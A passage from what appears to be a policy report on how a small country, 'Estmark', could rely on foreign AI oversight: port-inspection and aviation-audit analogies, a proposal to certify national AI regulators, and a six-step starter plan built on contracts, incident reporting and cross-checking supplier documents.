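Shipping has a partial answer to forum shopping. Owners can register a ship in almost any country, including some with lax inspectors. Since 1982, a group of mostly European maritime authorities has inspected foreign ships that call at their ports, and it publishes lists of good and bad flag states based on how often it detains their ships. A country that relies on other authorities' AI findings could do something similar on a small scale by accepting findings only from a published list of authorities, checking a few facts in each report against other evidence, and removing any authority whose reports are repeatedly wrong.

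### Certifying whole countries

A more ambitious idea is to check governments instead of companies. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would set minimum standards for how countries oversee AI and certify the countries that meet them. National regulators would still supervise developers. Participating states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Developers' secrets could stay with their national regulator, because the international inspectors would mostly examine the regulator's work.

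Trager and colleagues took the idea from aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The bodies that assess governments in these fields can't force them to comply, but a poor assessment can be expensive. The UN's aviation agency audits how well governments oversee their airlines. The United States also rates other governments' oversight, and after it downgraded Mexico's aviation authority in May 2021, Mexican airlines couldn't add routes to the United States until September 2023. The Financial Action Task Force publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering. A 2021 study by economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its economic output.

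This would appeal to Estmark, which could check whether the country that supervises Quillon has a certificate and would not have to judge Quillon. But the sanctions only work if the largest markets apply them, and the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, would have to accept inspections of their own regulators. Neither has shown much interest. Experience with money laundering also shows that governments learn to pass the right laws faster than they learn to enforce them. In 2022 the task force reported that 76% of countries had largely put its rules into law, but it found much weaker results when it checked whether the rules worked.

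Nobody has set up such an organisation for AI, and Estmark can't do so alone. It can push for common definitions and report formats, which any later scheme would need.

### What a small state could do first

Estmark could set up a modest arrangement within a year with two officials and a lawyer:

1. Put conditions in every new public contract for frontier AI. The developer must name the version it supplies, report incidents within 72 hours, and pay damages for false statements about safety. This comes first because no other step on the list gives Estmark anything to enforce.
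2. Name one office to receive the reports and publish its address, so that employees and hospitals also know where to send a warning.
3. Ask each supplier for a copy of what it already publishes or files elsewhere, including its framework, its transparency reports, its OECD answers and, from 2028, its Illinois audit report. A manager should sign a statement that the set is complete.
4. Request a sharing agreement with New York's AI office and a contact at the AI Office in Brussels. Either may say no, but a letter is cheap.
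5. List the foreign authorities and verifiers whose findings the ministry accepts, with a sentence on what each kind of finding can prove.
6. Publish a page that shows which suppliers have answered and which haven't.

Two officials could manage this. They should spend most of their time looking for differences between documents, such as a version number that appears in a sales contract but in no test report. This work requires patience more than technical training.

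These steps might not reveal Quillon's skipped test before 2028, because the evidence is in logs that no outsider has to see. Estmark should ask in the contract for the full Illinois report under a confidentiality agreement. Until it has that report, the ministry can treat Quillon's claim as unverified and limit what the model may do. A hospital is less exposed if the claim is false when it lets the model draft letters but has a doctor approve every change to a patient's medicine.
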